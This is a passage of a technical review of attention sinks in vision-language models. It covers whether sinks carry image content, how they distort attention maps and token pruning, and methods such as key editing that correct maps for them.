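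At each layer, they compared the average hidden states of sinks that arise in the encoder, those that arise in the language model, and five random ordinary tokens. They chose the five from tokens that never became sinks at any layer, and used the same positions throughout the model.

Accuracy was higher for both kinds of sink than for ordinary tokens on all four properties, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The gap was largest for counting. For colour and shape, it gradually closed in deeper layers. Accuracy for the sinks stayed stable or rose with depth, so the language model doesn't erase this content when it gives a token massive activations.

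#### A weak baseline

Both studies compared the sinks with only five random patches, and much of a CLEVR scene is plain background. If objects covered 15% of the image, all five patches would be background in 44% of scenes (0.85⁵). The encoder mixes some information between patches, so a background token can still reflect nearby objects, but it is a poor source for counting everything in the scene.

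The probes therefore show that a few sinks contain more information about the whole image than a few random patches do, but not that the sinks contain anything missing from the hundreds of ordinary tokens the language model also receives. A probe given all the ordinary tokens would test that. Five tokens from the objects themselves would also be a stricter comparison than five random ones.

#### Why decodable content may not be passed on

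A probe has its own trained weights, so it can pick out any direction that predicts the label, even one that the model's attention heads, whose weights are fixed, may ignore. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't necessarily use the information in a hidden state.

Normalisation may explain part of the gap in sinks with massive activations. Suppose that two tokens contain the same image content, a vector of length 20, and that one also has a massive activation of 200 in another coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates, normalisation scales both tokens to length 64:

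| | Length of content before normalisation | Length of content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 20 | 64 |
| Sink | 20 | 6.4 |

Before normalisation, a probe could recover the content equally well from both tokens. Afterwards, the sink's content is a tenth as long. If the value matrix largely ignores the massive coordinate, the sink's value vector will also be about a tenth as long, roughly as in the full-attention models above. The sink would then hold decodable content but pass on little of it, so the two findings would be consistent.

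### Evidence from encoder-born sinks inside the language model

Luo and colleagues go further than probes and argue that the language model uses sinks that arise in the vision encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they identified these sinks as tokens with a norm of at least 100 in the vision encoder, and found three to five per image. Over 1,000 image–question pairs, each of these sinks received an average of 1.13% of the attention from output tokens, compared with 1.27% for a sink that arises in the language model and 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

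These figures are evidently shares of in-image attention, because they add up to almost exactly 100% across the four encoder-born sinks, seven language-model-born sinks and 565 ordinary tokens. This supports Choi and colleagues over Fan and colleagues on whether encoder-born sinks attract attention.

But the two kinds of sink together receive only about 13% of the in-image attention. Each sink gets about seven times the uniform share on average, far below the threshold of 100 times that defines sinks in the newer models. Some individual layers and heads may have stronger sinks. Still, conclusions about tokens that receive seven times the uniform share may not apply to those that receive a thousand times the uniform share.

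#### From sinks to words

Luo and colleagues tested whether the language model can interpret a sink's content, using 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people. They blocked attention to the image tokens so that the tokens passed through the language model without exchanging information, then converted the tokens' final hidden states into words. The sinks often produced words related to the main object, while other image tokens did so far less often.

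This experiment gives stronger evidence than a probe in one respect, because the language model's own layers produced the words. The information must have come from the encoder, since the tokens could not collect it from each other inside the language model. The experiment doesn't show that text tokens retrieve the content when the model answers a question. The lower score for ordinary tokens is unsurprising, because many of them represent background.

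Their attention maps from inside CLIP are less informative. In three images, tokens spread widely across the foreground or background attended to the sink, while an ordinary token drew attention mostly from nearby patches. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the sink captures broad context. However, these maps show which tokens receive the sink's content, not where that content came from. Maps of what the sink itself attends to would be better evidence that it gathers information from the whole image.

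#### Answering with only the sinks

Luo and colleagues tested how the content of visual sinks affects the model's answers to 600 questions from five benchmarks. They ran the model with only the sinks from the vision encoder as visual input, and then with only the other image tokens. GPT-4o rated each image for complexity and each question for how much it depended on the whole scene. The researchers then divided the questions into global tasks with simple images, local tasks with complex images and detailed questions, and a mixed group.

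The model did well on global tasks when it was given only the sinks, a handful of tokens in place of hundreds. Removing the sinks improved its performance on local tasks. The researchers concluded that the sinks provide a summary of the image, which helps with global tasks but interferes with tasks that need detail.

The result for global tasks shows at most that the sinks can be enough, not that the full model depends on them. It may also overstate what the sinks provide, because the global group consisted of simple images and the questions came partly from ScienceQA and MathVista, where the text alone can sometimes narrow down the answer. Runs with no image, and runs with an equal number of random ordinary tokens in place of the sinks, would show how much of the performance comes from the sinks.

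#### Making the sinks easier to use

Under causal attention, a sink can pass information only to the tokens after it. Luo and colleagues therefore moved the sinks that arise in the vision encoder to the front of the image sequence, along with their position embeddings, so that all other image tokens could attend to them. They did this in four models without retraining them: InternVL2.5-4B, Phi-3.5-Vision, DeepSeek-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D.

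The average over four general benchmarks rose by 0.4 points or less in every model. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, scores rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These gains are compatible with the sinks holding useful context, but they are small, and confirming that explanation would require a control that moves an equal number of ordinary tokens.

They also trained models with separate projectors for sinks and other tokens, plus a mechanism that weighted the two groups according to the question. The average score on the same four benchmarks rose by at most 0.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, but by up to 5.8 points for a smaller model built on Phi-2. The larger gain shows that handling the two groups separately can help, but not how much an ordinary model, with one projector for all tokens, depends on its sinks.

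Checkpoints from one of the trained models with separate projectors help show when the language model starts to treat these tokens differently. While training updated only the projectors, no coordinate of the encoder-born sinks stood out in the language model, and the largest value across the four checkpoints was 9. After 400 steps of joint training, one coordinate had reached 44, and it remained the largest at the later checkpoints. The encoder was unchanged throughout, so the language model and projectors must have developed this response. The response could help the model use the sinks, or help it distinguish and ignore them.

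### Rescaling attention one layer at a time

Choi and colleagues tested how answers change when encoder-born sinks gain or lose attention relative to the rest of the image. At one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B at a time, they multiplied the keys of the encoder-born sinks by one coefficient and the keys of all other image tokens by another. The logit between query i and image token j then becomes

$$s_{g(j)}\, \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

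where s is the coefficient for the token's group g. The two coefficients always added up to 1, giving 11 settings from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They tried every setting at each of the 32 layers on MMStar and CV-Bench, two benchmarks that cover perception, reasoning and spatial questions.

For MMStar, the published results give the best outcome within each block of four layers, as a change from the unmodified model:

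| Layers | Fine-grained perception | Coarse perception | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +5.7 | −3.1 | +4.3 |
| 4–7 | +6.5 | −4.3 | +7.1 |
| 8–11 | +3.7 | −1.9 | +3.9 |
| 12–15 | +2.9 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| 16–19 | +2.9 | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| 20–23 | +2.1 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| 24–27 | +2.5 | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| 28–31 | +2.9 | −3.9 | −0.9 |

Fine-grained perception improved by up to 6.5 points, while coarse perception fell by up to 4.3 points even with the best setting. Choi and colleagues conclude that sinks help with the overall scene but can suppress the evidence needed for details. In a sweep on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the effects also varied by task and layer.

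#### How much of the gain is selection?

The researchers chose the best setting on the same questions they used to report the gain. Each block has 44 combinations of layer and setting, and the best of 44 can score well by chance. Each MMStar category has 250 questions, so a gain of 6.5 points is about 16 more correct answers.

Suppose a setting has no real benefit but changes whether 25 of the 250 answers are correct, with improvements and errors equally likely. The net change then has a standard deviation of 5 questions, or 2 points, and the best of 44 independent settings would gain about 4 points on average. The real settings are related to one another, so picking the best one probably inflates the gain by less than this, but the inflation could still account for much of the gain at some layers. A gate that the researchers trained on other data gained at most 2.4 points in the same category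 at layers other than layer 2.

Choi and colleagues present these results as an upper bound, not a usable method. They also found that the exact setting often mattered little. In 73% of the 320 combinations of layer and task, the best setting beat the next best by less than 0.5 points, which is about one question in an MMStar category.

Selection can't explain the loss in coarse perception, because choosing the best setting would reduce a loss. But the loss may come from shrinking the keys rather than from changing the balance between sinks and other tokens. Since the coefficients add up to 1, no setting reproduces the unmodified model, where both are 1. Every setting shrinks at least one group's keys, and most shrink both, which may make the layer attend to the image less effectively.

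#### What a smaller key does

A smaller coefficient also doesn't always mean less attention. Shrinking a key moves its logit towards zero, which lowers the logit's exponential in the softmax if the logit was positive and raises it if the logit was negative:

| Original logit | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |

A coefficient of zero keeps the tokens available but gives them all the same logit for every query. The setting (1, 0) therefore leaves the encoder-born sinks unchanged but makes the layer attend equally to all other image tokens, so it can no longer select the patches that match the question. A benefit from this setting could come from spreading attention evenly over the image rather than from strengthening the sinks.

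This makes it hard to attribute any of the changes specifically to the sinks. Applying the same coefficients to an equal number of randomly chosen image tokens would provide a baseline, as would varying the sinks' coefficient while leaving the other keys at 1.

In a further sweep, Choi and colleagues gave language-model-born sinks their own coefficient. This improved the best result by only 0.2 points on average across 232 combinations of layer and task. They attribute the small effect to both kinds of sink containing similar content. Another explanation is that language-model-born sinks have short value vectors, so changing how much attention they receive has little effect. This fits the contribution norms Kang and colleagues measured.

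### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies examined different tokens. As Choi and colleagues point out, Kang and colleagues analysed sinks that form in the language model, while Luo and colleagues analysed sinks that form in the vision encoder. Inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sinks from the encoder have their largest values in coordinates 982, 2494 and 3263, but the sink-dimension score uses only coordinates 1415 and 2533. The masking test therefore probably left most of the encoder's sinks in place.

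| Sinks | Is image content decodable? | Contribution to attention output | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model-born, LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | Small | Little when text tokens can't attend to them |
| Encoder-born, LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | Unclear | Possible, but without adequate controls |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and 4B, InternVL3.5-8B, Pixtral-12B | Unclear | Small | Little after an edit to their keys |
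| Gemma-4 | Unclear | Large | Unclear |

Choi and colleagues can use probes to decode scene properties from sinks that arise in the language model, and Kang and colleagues can block text tokens from attending to these sinks with little effect. These findings are compatible because the model need not use everything a hidden state contains. Given the probe results, Kang and colleagues' description of the sinks as having limited semantic information is too strong, but their claim that the sinks contribute little still holds.

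Researchers disagree about the role of sinks that form in the vision encoder. Luo and colleagues assign them a "crucial role", while Fan and colleagues hold that the language model makes little use of them. Fan and colleagues also find that these sinks look nearly the same in every image, which is compatible with the probe results. Even when the cosine similarity between images is 0.99, about a tenth of each vector's length is free to vary if the variation is unrelated from one image to the next, and that can be enough to identify a cat.

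The word-decoding experiment makes it likely that the language model can interpret this varying part. It is much less certain whether an unmodified model relies on it. The large effects come from runs that removed most of the image, used settings chosen on the test questions, or used models with a new projector. Moving the sinks to the front brought only small gains. The most useful missing experiment would compare removing only the encoder-born sinks with removing the same number of ordinary background tokens, using the full model as the baseline.

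## How do visual sinks mislead readers of attention maps?

People usually take a bright patch in an attention map to mean that the model found the patch relevant to the question, and they infer from this that the patch's content went into the answer. The same reasoning underlies methods that enlarge the most-attended region of an image, pick out heads that locate objects, or discard the image tokens with the least attention.

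Visual sinks can make either step fail. Their keys match almost any query, so a high weight doesn't show that a patch is relevant to the question. In the full-attention models, their value vectors are also short, so they contribute less than their weights suggest. In Gemma-4, only the first step fails, because a bright patch does affect what the model computes but doesn't mark the object the question asks about.

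Sinks also cause the opposite mistake. A patch that looks dark beside a sink may be receiving many times its even share of attention.

### The same bright patches for a different question

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found an overlap of 0.73 to 0.92 between sink sets after changing the question. This is higher than it may sound, because the sets are small. If two sets of four sinks differ by one token, they share three of five distinct tokens, an overlap of 0.6. The average would be 0.8 if half the images kept the same four sinks and the other half exchanged one.

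A reader who sees the attention map for only one question can't tell that the same patches would also be bright for other questions. The patches look like a response to that question, and the reader can often think of a reason why the model would attend to them.

Stable attention doesn't prove that a patch is irrelevant. A large face in the foreground might attract attention under any prompt because it matters for most questions about the photograph. The object boxes in V\* help to distinguish such patches from irrelevant ones.

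### Where the most-attended token lands

These boxes are so small that a token picked at random would land in one less than 0.5% of the time. The table shows how often the most-attended image token was in the box, first at the layer where sinks have their largest share of in-image attention and then at each model's best layer:

| Model | Layer where sinks peak | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 80% |
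| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 82% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14% | 62% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 24% |

In six of these seven models, the brightest token at the peak layer was never on the object. But in five of the seven, the brightest token at the model's best layer was on the object in more than half of the images, over 100 times the chance rate. Two people who mapped the same answer from the same model at different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model found the object.

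The contrast between the two layers comes partly from how they are chosen. Sinks are outside the box by definition, and the peak layer is the one where they receive the most attention, so the object is unlikely to rank first there. The best layer is the most favourable one for each model, and finding it requires the boxes, which an unmarked photograph lacks.

How often the brightest token falls on the object depends on the model and the layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this rate peaks around the middle of the model and drops to zero once the sinks become the brightest tokens. In InternVL3.5-8B, which has weaker sinks, the brightest token still falls on the object in some images as the sinks grow. In Pixtral-12B, the single sink is brighter than the object at every layer, so the brightest token doesn't locate the object at any layer.

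A map can also miss the object without any strong sinks. In the first quarter of the layers, the brightest token was in the object's box on at most 9% of images in all ten models. At layer 13 of InternVL3-8B, sinks received 2% of the in-image attention, but the brightest token was in the box on 5% of images, compared with 76% at the model's best layer. A poor map is therefore not enough to show that sinks are the cause.

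The rate also depends only on which token ranks first. In the upper half of the layers, tokens on the object typically receive 10 to 100 times the uniform share of attention, which is a strong response to the question, but sinks receive even more.

### What averaging hides

Many attention maps average over all heads in a layer, and some also average over layers. *SAGE* warns that combining layers hides the difference between middle layers, which respond to the prompt, and early and late layers, which barely respond to it. Averaging over heads hides similar differences among the heads of a single layer.

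*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* measured how much of each head's in-image attention went to sinks and how much went to the object, at each model's peak layer. In every model with strong sinks, heads that attended more to sinks tended to attend less to the object.

Some negative correlation is unavoidable, since attention to a sink can't also go to the object. But the object is so small that a head could easily attend strongly to both. A head that puts 80% of its in-image attention on sinks has 20% left, enough to give the object about 50 times its uniform share. In practice, such heads gave the object only 0.1 times its uniform share, while heads that put less than half of their in-image attention on sinks gave it 10 to 30 times. The heads that attend mostly to sinks and the heads that locate objects are therefore largely different.

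Even at a layer where the averaged map never has its brightest token on the object, some heads strongly favour the object. A made-up layer with ten heads shows how the average loses them:

| | Attention to the sink, per head | Attention to the object, per head |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heads that feed the sink | 16% | 0% |
| Two heads that locate the object | 0% | 1% |
| **Average over ten heads** | **12.8%** | **0.2%** |

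The sink appears 64 times as strong as the object, partly because more heads attend to it but mostly because each of those heads gives it a much larger weight. Averaging over layers has the same problem, because a late layer that gives the sink 40% of its attention contributes far more to the average than a middle layer that gives the object 2%.

Showing heads separately avoids this, but then the author has to choose which heads to show. With dozens of layers and dozens of heads in each, someone looking for a map that highlights the right object will often find one. That map shows only that one head attended to the object, and the model may have relied mainly on other heads.

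### How one sink flattens a heatmap

Heatmaps usually show the lowest attention value in the darkest colour and the highest in the brightest, so a single extreme value compresses all the others into a narrow range of colours.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest image token receives 25% of the in-image attention on average over the measured layers. Suppose that an image has 3,300 tokens, one of which is a sink with this share. Another ten tokens cover the object and receive 30 times the uniform share each, and the remaining 3,289 tokens divide the rest evenly. The last four columns give each token's position on the colour scale, from 0% (darkest) to 100% (brightest):

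| | Share of in-image attention, per token | Ordinary scale | Scale capped at the top 0.1% of tokens | Logarithmic scale | Sink left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Object | 0.91% | 4% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Background | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An object token receives 45 times as much attention as a background token, but the two are almost the same colour on the ordinary scale, so the map appears to show that the model attended to only one spot. Raising the object tokens' attention from 10 to 100 times the uniform level moves them only from 1% to 12% of the scale.

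The same attention values look different on the other scales. Capping the scale makes the sink and the object equally bright, as if the model had attended to both equally. A logarithmic scale makes the object clearly visible but still much dimmer than the sink. Only leaving out the sink makes the object the brightest part of the map, and that requires knowing which token is the sink.

Rescaling each map separately also makes the maps hard to compare. If the sink's share of attention rose from 10% to 25% while the object's share stayed the same, the object would fade from about 9% of the scale to 4%. A reader comparing two layers could easily mistake this for a drop in attention to the object.

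How much a sink flattens the map depends on the model. The largest single share was 57% in Pixtral-12B, which would flatten the map further, but only 4% in Qwen3-VL-2B. With a 4% maximum, the object tokens in the example would reach 22% of the ordinary scale and be visible. A plotting method that works well for a model with weak sinks may therefore fail for a larger model in the same family.

### Total attention to the image

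Researchers often add up the attention to all image tokens, regardless of where in the image it falls, and treat the total as a measure of how much a model relies on the image. Kang and colleagues cite several studies that conclude from this total that multimodal models attend too little to images compared with text.

Sinks inflate both sides of the comparison between attention to text and attention to the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, counting the text sink's 74% share as attention to text makes the model appear to neglect the image, though the text sink has nothing to do with the question. About 70% of the attention the image receives also goes to its own sinks, so most of the attention being compared has little to do with the content of either the text or the image.

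Total attention to the image can also fall substantially with little effect on accuracy. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* edited the visual sinks' keys in the four full-attention models with strong sinks, so that the sinks no longer drew extra attention. The text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention to the object stayed about the same. Accuracy on V\* changed by at most three points.

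The largest shift was in InternVL3.5-8B, where the text sink's share of the question's attention rose from 44% to 65%, averaged over the measured layers. The image can't have held more than 56% before the edit, so if the extra 21 points came from the image, its share fell by at least 37%. The edited model still gave the same answer as the original on 94% of questions. If total attention measured reliance on the image, a fall of this size should have changed more answers.

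Despite this result, comparing totals across questions is still useful if sinks take the same amount of attention each time, because the differences then reflect the other patches. But sinks absorb attention from heads that have no useful information to retrieve, and the number of such heads probably varies from word to word. A higher total can then mean that there are more of these heads.

Changes in attention over a long answer are also ambiguous. The same paper cites evidence that attention to the image fades as a model writes out its reasoning. The drop could come from the sinks, the informative patches or both. Part of it could also come from the softmax, because each new token takes a share of the attention and can lower the image's share even if the image tokens' scores before the softmax are unchanged. Reporting sinks and other image tokens separately would show which of them lost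 attention, but not how much of the loss was due to the added tokens.

Comparing models is even riskier, because sinks take most of the in-image attention in Pixtral-12B and almost none in InternVL3-8B. The same total attention to the image would therefore include much less attention to non-sink image tokens in Pixtral-12B than in InternVL3-8B.

### Choosing heads by their attention to the image

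Totals cause a related error when researchers look for the heads that process visual information. Kang and colleagues point out that a head can give the image a large total just by feeding its sinks. They therefore calculate the fraction of a head's in-image attention that goes to tokens other than sinks, which they call the visual non-sink ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image},\, j \notin S} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_{ij}}$$

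Kang and colleagues first discard heads that give the image less than 20% of their attention. They then keep the remaining heads whose ratio reaches a threshold, which they set between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the type of task.

Two made-up heads show why the second step matters:

| | Total attention to the image | Attention to sinks | Attention to other patches | Visual non-sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
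| Head A | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Head B | 30% | 3% | 27% | 0.9 |

Head B gives more than five times as much attention to ordinary patches as head A does, but it ranks below head A by total attention and above it by the ratio.

In Kang and colleagues' examples, which include questions about a skateboard and a red coat, heads with a high ratio concentrate on the relevant part of the picture, while heads with a low ratio have scattered patterns. A few pictures are limited evidence, but head-by-head measurements on V\*, which use marked objects and newer models, support the same conclusion.

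A head can have a high ratio without locating anything. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, ten of which are sinks, has a ratio of 0.98. The ratio also depends on identifying the sinks correctly. Kang and colleagues use the sink-dimension score, which can miss sinks that originate in the vision encoder, and attention to a missed sink counts as attention to image content.

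The initial 20% cut-off keeps some of the original problem, because it would discard a head that gives 15% of its attention to the object and none to sinks before the ratio could show how selective it is. Applying the cut-off to attention outside the sinks would better fit the reason for using the ratio.

### Pruning image tokens

Pruning methods make multimodal models faster by discarding image tokens. Many keep the tokens that receive the most attention, so they tend to keep sinks. The consequences depend on how many tokens remain and on whether the method uses attention from the vision encoder or the language model.

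#### Attention in the vision encoder

*SinkPruner* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied pruning based on encoder attention. CLIP adds a token called CLS, which summarises the whole image rather than representing any patch. Methods such as VisionZip rank patches by how much attention they receive from CLS.

This ranking puts high-norm outliers at the top. In the encoder features that Li and colleagues examined, most image tokens had norms below 60, while about 1% had norms between 60 and 250. These outliers consistently received the most attention from CLS. They were usually in plain areas such as sky or walls, and their vectors were nearly identical, so a method that keeps several of them stores mostly redundant information.

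For LLaVA-1.5, 1% of the 576 image tokens is about six. Wasting six places hardly matters if a pruner keeps half the image, but they would make up 9% of the selection if it keeps 64 tokens and 19% if it keeps 32. Li and colleagues removed the outliers before VisionZip selected its tokens, keeping the number of tokens the same. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of image understanding, the share of the full model's accuracy that VisionZip retained rose from 92.9% to 94.9% with 64 tokens, and from 89.2% to 91.8% with 32. The gains are modest, and the slightly larger gain with 32 tokens is consistent with the idea that outliers displace useful patches.

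Their own pruner merges the outliers into one average token instead of dropping them. A comparison of three versions shows what this adds:

| Treatment of the outliers | MME | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1,705.6 | 59.9 |
| Dropped | 1,737.0 | 60.2 |
| Merged into one token | 1,754.1 | 61.6 |

Merging accounts for 1.4 of the 1.7 points gained on MMBench, although Li and colleagues describe it as only slightly better than dropping. These differences are small enough to treat with caution, especially since the full method scores 62.8 on MMBench in the paper's main comparison at 64 tokens, where its MME score is the same as here.

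There is evidence that the outlier tokens are not empty. The encoder can write new information into a token that started as plain sky, and Luo and colleagues could identify objects from outlier tokens far better than from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues argue that discarding the outliers loses nothing because the original patches look like their neighbours, but this overlooks what the encoder may have added. Both findings are compatible with keeping one summary token and discarding its duplicates. If so, ranking tokens by attention is wrong mainly because it keeps too many copies.

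#### Attention in the language model

Evidence that sinks harm pruning inside the language model is weaker. FastV, which ranks image tokens by attention in the language model, retained 74% of LLaVA-1.5's performance with 64 tokens, compared with 93% for VisionZip. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to sinks and thinly spread attention. But the two methods also differ in where they prune and in which tokens' attention they use for ranking, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sinks.

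One of their own experiments has the same limitation. MMBench accuracy fell by 10.2 points when they removed the entire first stage of their pruner and relied on attention in the language model. They take this as evidence that sinks overwhelm the language model, but that stage also selects salient patches and removes near-duplicates. When they kept the outliers but left the rest of the stage in place, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

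The most direct test of sinks in the language model is the pruning experiment described earlier from *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. Dropping the sinks at layer 20 of Qwen3-VL-8B changed no answers.

The number of tokens kept can explain much of this. The pruner kept 825 tokens, a quarter of about 3,300, so the four sinks took up about 0.5% of the places, and dropping them would make room for only four other patches. The top of the ranking was badly wrong, but the pruner kept enough tokens for the error to have little effect. If it kept only 32, the same four sinks would take up an eighth of the places. Repeating the test with 32 tokens, and at an earlier layer, would show whether the error starts to reduce accuracy.

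## How can an attention map be corrected for visual sinks?

A reader can correct an attention map in two ways: leave the model as it is and change only what the map displays, or change the model's computation so that sinks no longer attract extra attention. The main methods differ in what they require:

| Correction | What it requires | Changes the model's computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide tokens with a high sink-dimension score | Hidden states and the model's sink dimensions | No |
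| Hide tokens above an attention threshold | Attention weights | No |
| Read only certain layers | A way to choose the layers | No |
| Add a register to the vision encoder | The neurons that produce the encoder's outliers | Yes |
| Edit the sinks' keys | The keys of the image tokens and the text sink | Yes |

### Hiding tokens by their sink-dimension score

Kang and colleagues hid the image tokens with a sink-dimension score of 20 or more. In their example maps, which they judged by eye, the bright patches unrelated to the word disappeared.

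Morini, Sarto and colleagues (2026), in *Look Twice*, used the same score to choose crops and measured how well the crops fit. Their method answers questions about a photograph using retrieved encyclopedia text. It finds the words in the question that name the object, such as "female butterfly", and averages the attention from those words to each image token over the middle half of the layers. It then sets the attention to zero for tokens with high sink-dimension scores and draws a box centred on the average position of the remaining attention, extending two standard deviations in each direction.

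To find a new model's sink dimensions, they ran 100 prompts and picked the coordinates where the first token consistently had large values. One prompt should be almost enough, because the first token's hidden state doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. They found coordinate 1838 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and coordinates 233 and 2276 for InternVL3.5-8B.

They tested the filter on MS-COCO photographs in which the object's box covered 25% to 50% of the image. Overlap here means the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together:

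| | Mean overlap with the true box | Overlap of at least 50% | Part of the object inside the crop | Part of the crop on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 39% | 8% of cases | 99.9% | 39% |
| High-scoring tokens hidden | 49% | 44% of cases | 87% | 55% |

The improvement is large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from removing sinks. The cut-off is the 25th percentile of the scores, so the filter hides three quarters of the image tokens, far more than any count of sinks. Hiding only the top quarter still gave an overlap of at least 50% in 40% of cases. The tests included no cut-off near the few per cent of tokens that are sinks.

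The method also extends its box two standard deviations each way, which can make the box very large. If attention were spread evenly over the image, with no sinks, the standard deviation would be 29% of the image's width and the box would be wider than the image. The unfiltered boxes contained almost the whole object and apparently most of the photograph, so diffuse background attention could have produced them. Tokens with low scores may also tend to lie on objects, which would make the score a rough background detector. Applying the filter to a completely flat map would test this, because any improvement would come from the score alone.

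When the model answered questions, the crops also gave little advantage over crops of a similar size from the centre of the image. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher with them on two benchmarks.

### Reading only certain layers

The raw map can be good enough at a model's best layer, but finding that layer required boxes around the objects.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* chose the layers where attention depended most on the question, without using boxes. It averaged layers 18 and 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B and used the same relative depths in the other full-attention models. These layers are close to where the sinks emerge in the Qwen3-based models, and a strong sink in one layer can distort the average of the two. A crop of the most-attended region of Qwen3-VL-8B's raw map contained the object's centre in only 22% of cases.

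Results from Morini and colleagues provide little support for preferring the middle layers. Using attention from either the first half or the middle half of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's layers gave 32.6% accuracy on Encyclopedic-VQA, a benchmark of questions that require encyclopedia knowledge. Using the last half gave 31.9%.

Choosing layers works better in Gemma-4, where the strong image sinks appear only in sliding-window layers. Crops from the raw maps of two full-attention layers contained the object's centre 84% of the time for the 12B model, 75% for E4B and 50% for E2B. The researchers picked these layers by comparing crops with the boxes on 60 V\* images that were also in the test set, so the rates may be slightly too high.

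### Removing outliers in the vision encoder

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* corrects the map before the image reaches the language model. Adding a test-time register to the vision encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B removed the encoder's outliers and the bright patches they had caused in the language model's attention map. Benchmark performance barely changed. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model had attended to the wrong place when locating the "man closest to us".

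The evidence that the maps improve consists of example maps averaged over all layers and heads. The method also targets only sinks that originate in the encoder, so sinks that form inside the language model may remain.

### Editing the sinks' keys

The method in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* changes the property that makes a token attract attention. At each layer, and for each set of keys that a group of heads shares, it works as follows:

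1. Compute the centred cosine between each image token's key and the text sink's key.
2. Select the image tokens with a centred cosine above 0.5.
3. If this selects more than 2% of the image tokens, leave the layer unedited.
4. Otherwise, shift each selected key along the text sink's direction until its component in that direction equals the median for all image keys.

With û as the text sink's key scaled to length one, and m as the median of the image keys' components along û, the edit is

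$$k' = k - (k \cdot \hat{u} - m)\,\hat{u}$$

Queries and values stay the same. The rest of the key also stays the same, so a selected token can still attract attention through its other features.

The target is the median rather than zero because of models like Pixtral-12B, whose ordinary image keys point away from the text sink. This made-up example adds an object that matches the query through the rest of its key:

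| | Match along the text sink's direction | Match from the rest of the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Object | −5 | 3 | −2 |
| Sink, unedited | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sink, component moved to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink, component moved to the median | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The sink still outranks the object at zero, but at the median it matches the query no better than an ordinary patch. If the sink also showed the object, it would keep the extra 3 and stay visible on the map, whereas hiding the token would remove it.

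In the full-attention models, every cosine threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 selects all the sinks, but 0.4 also selects ordinary tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper states that any threshold in this range gives the same edit, but 0.5 looks like a safer lower limit.

The 2% cap protects layers in which many ordinary image keys align with the text sink. The researchers set it by hand and did not test other values. It allows 66 edited tokens in an image of 3,300 tokens, but only 11 in LLaVA-1.5's 576. Choi and colleagues counted close to 11 sinks in that model, so the cap could block the edit when it is needed in models with few image tokens.

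### Effects on the map and the answers

The edit greatly changed the maps of the four full-attention models with strong sinks. These are the results on V\*, with the attention figures averaged over the measured layers:

| Model | Largest in-image share of one token | Brightest token on the object | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Accuracy | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
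| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

Individual layers can do better than these averages. At the better of the two middle layers the researchers use for cropping, the brightest token was on the object in 68% to 84% of images, depending on the model, for all full-attention models except Pixtral-12B, which reached 37%.

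The answers hardly changed, with 97% to 99% staying the same in three of the four models. But 97% also stayed the same in InternVL3-8B, where the method selects fewer than one token per image on average, so two runs of the unmodified model might agree about as often.

The effect also stayed small over longer outputs. InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B generated reasoning chains of up to 192 tokens for 60 questions, with the edit applied at every step. The KL divergence from the unedited model was a few thousandths and didn't grow along the chain. This was about ten times the difference caused by switching to another implementation of attention.

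The object became the brightest part of the map because the sinks no longer outranked it, not because attention to it rose. Suppose 18% of a question's attention goes to visual sinks, 0.5% to the object and 7.5% to the rest of the image. If the 18% moves to the text sink, the object still receives 0.5%, but its share of in-image attention rises from 2% to 6%. A map of the image alone would then make the object look three times as prominent.

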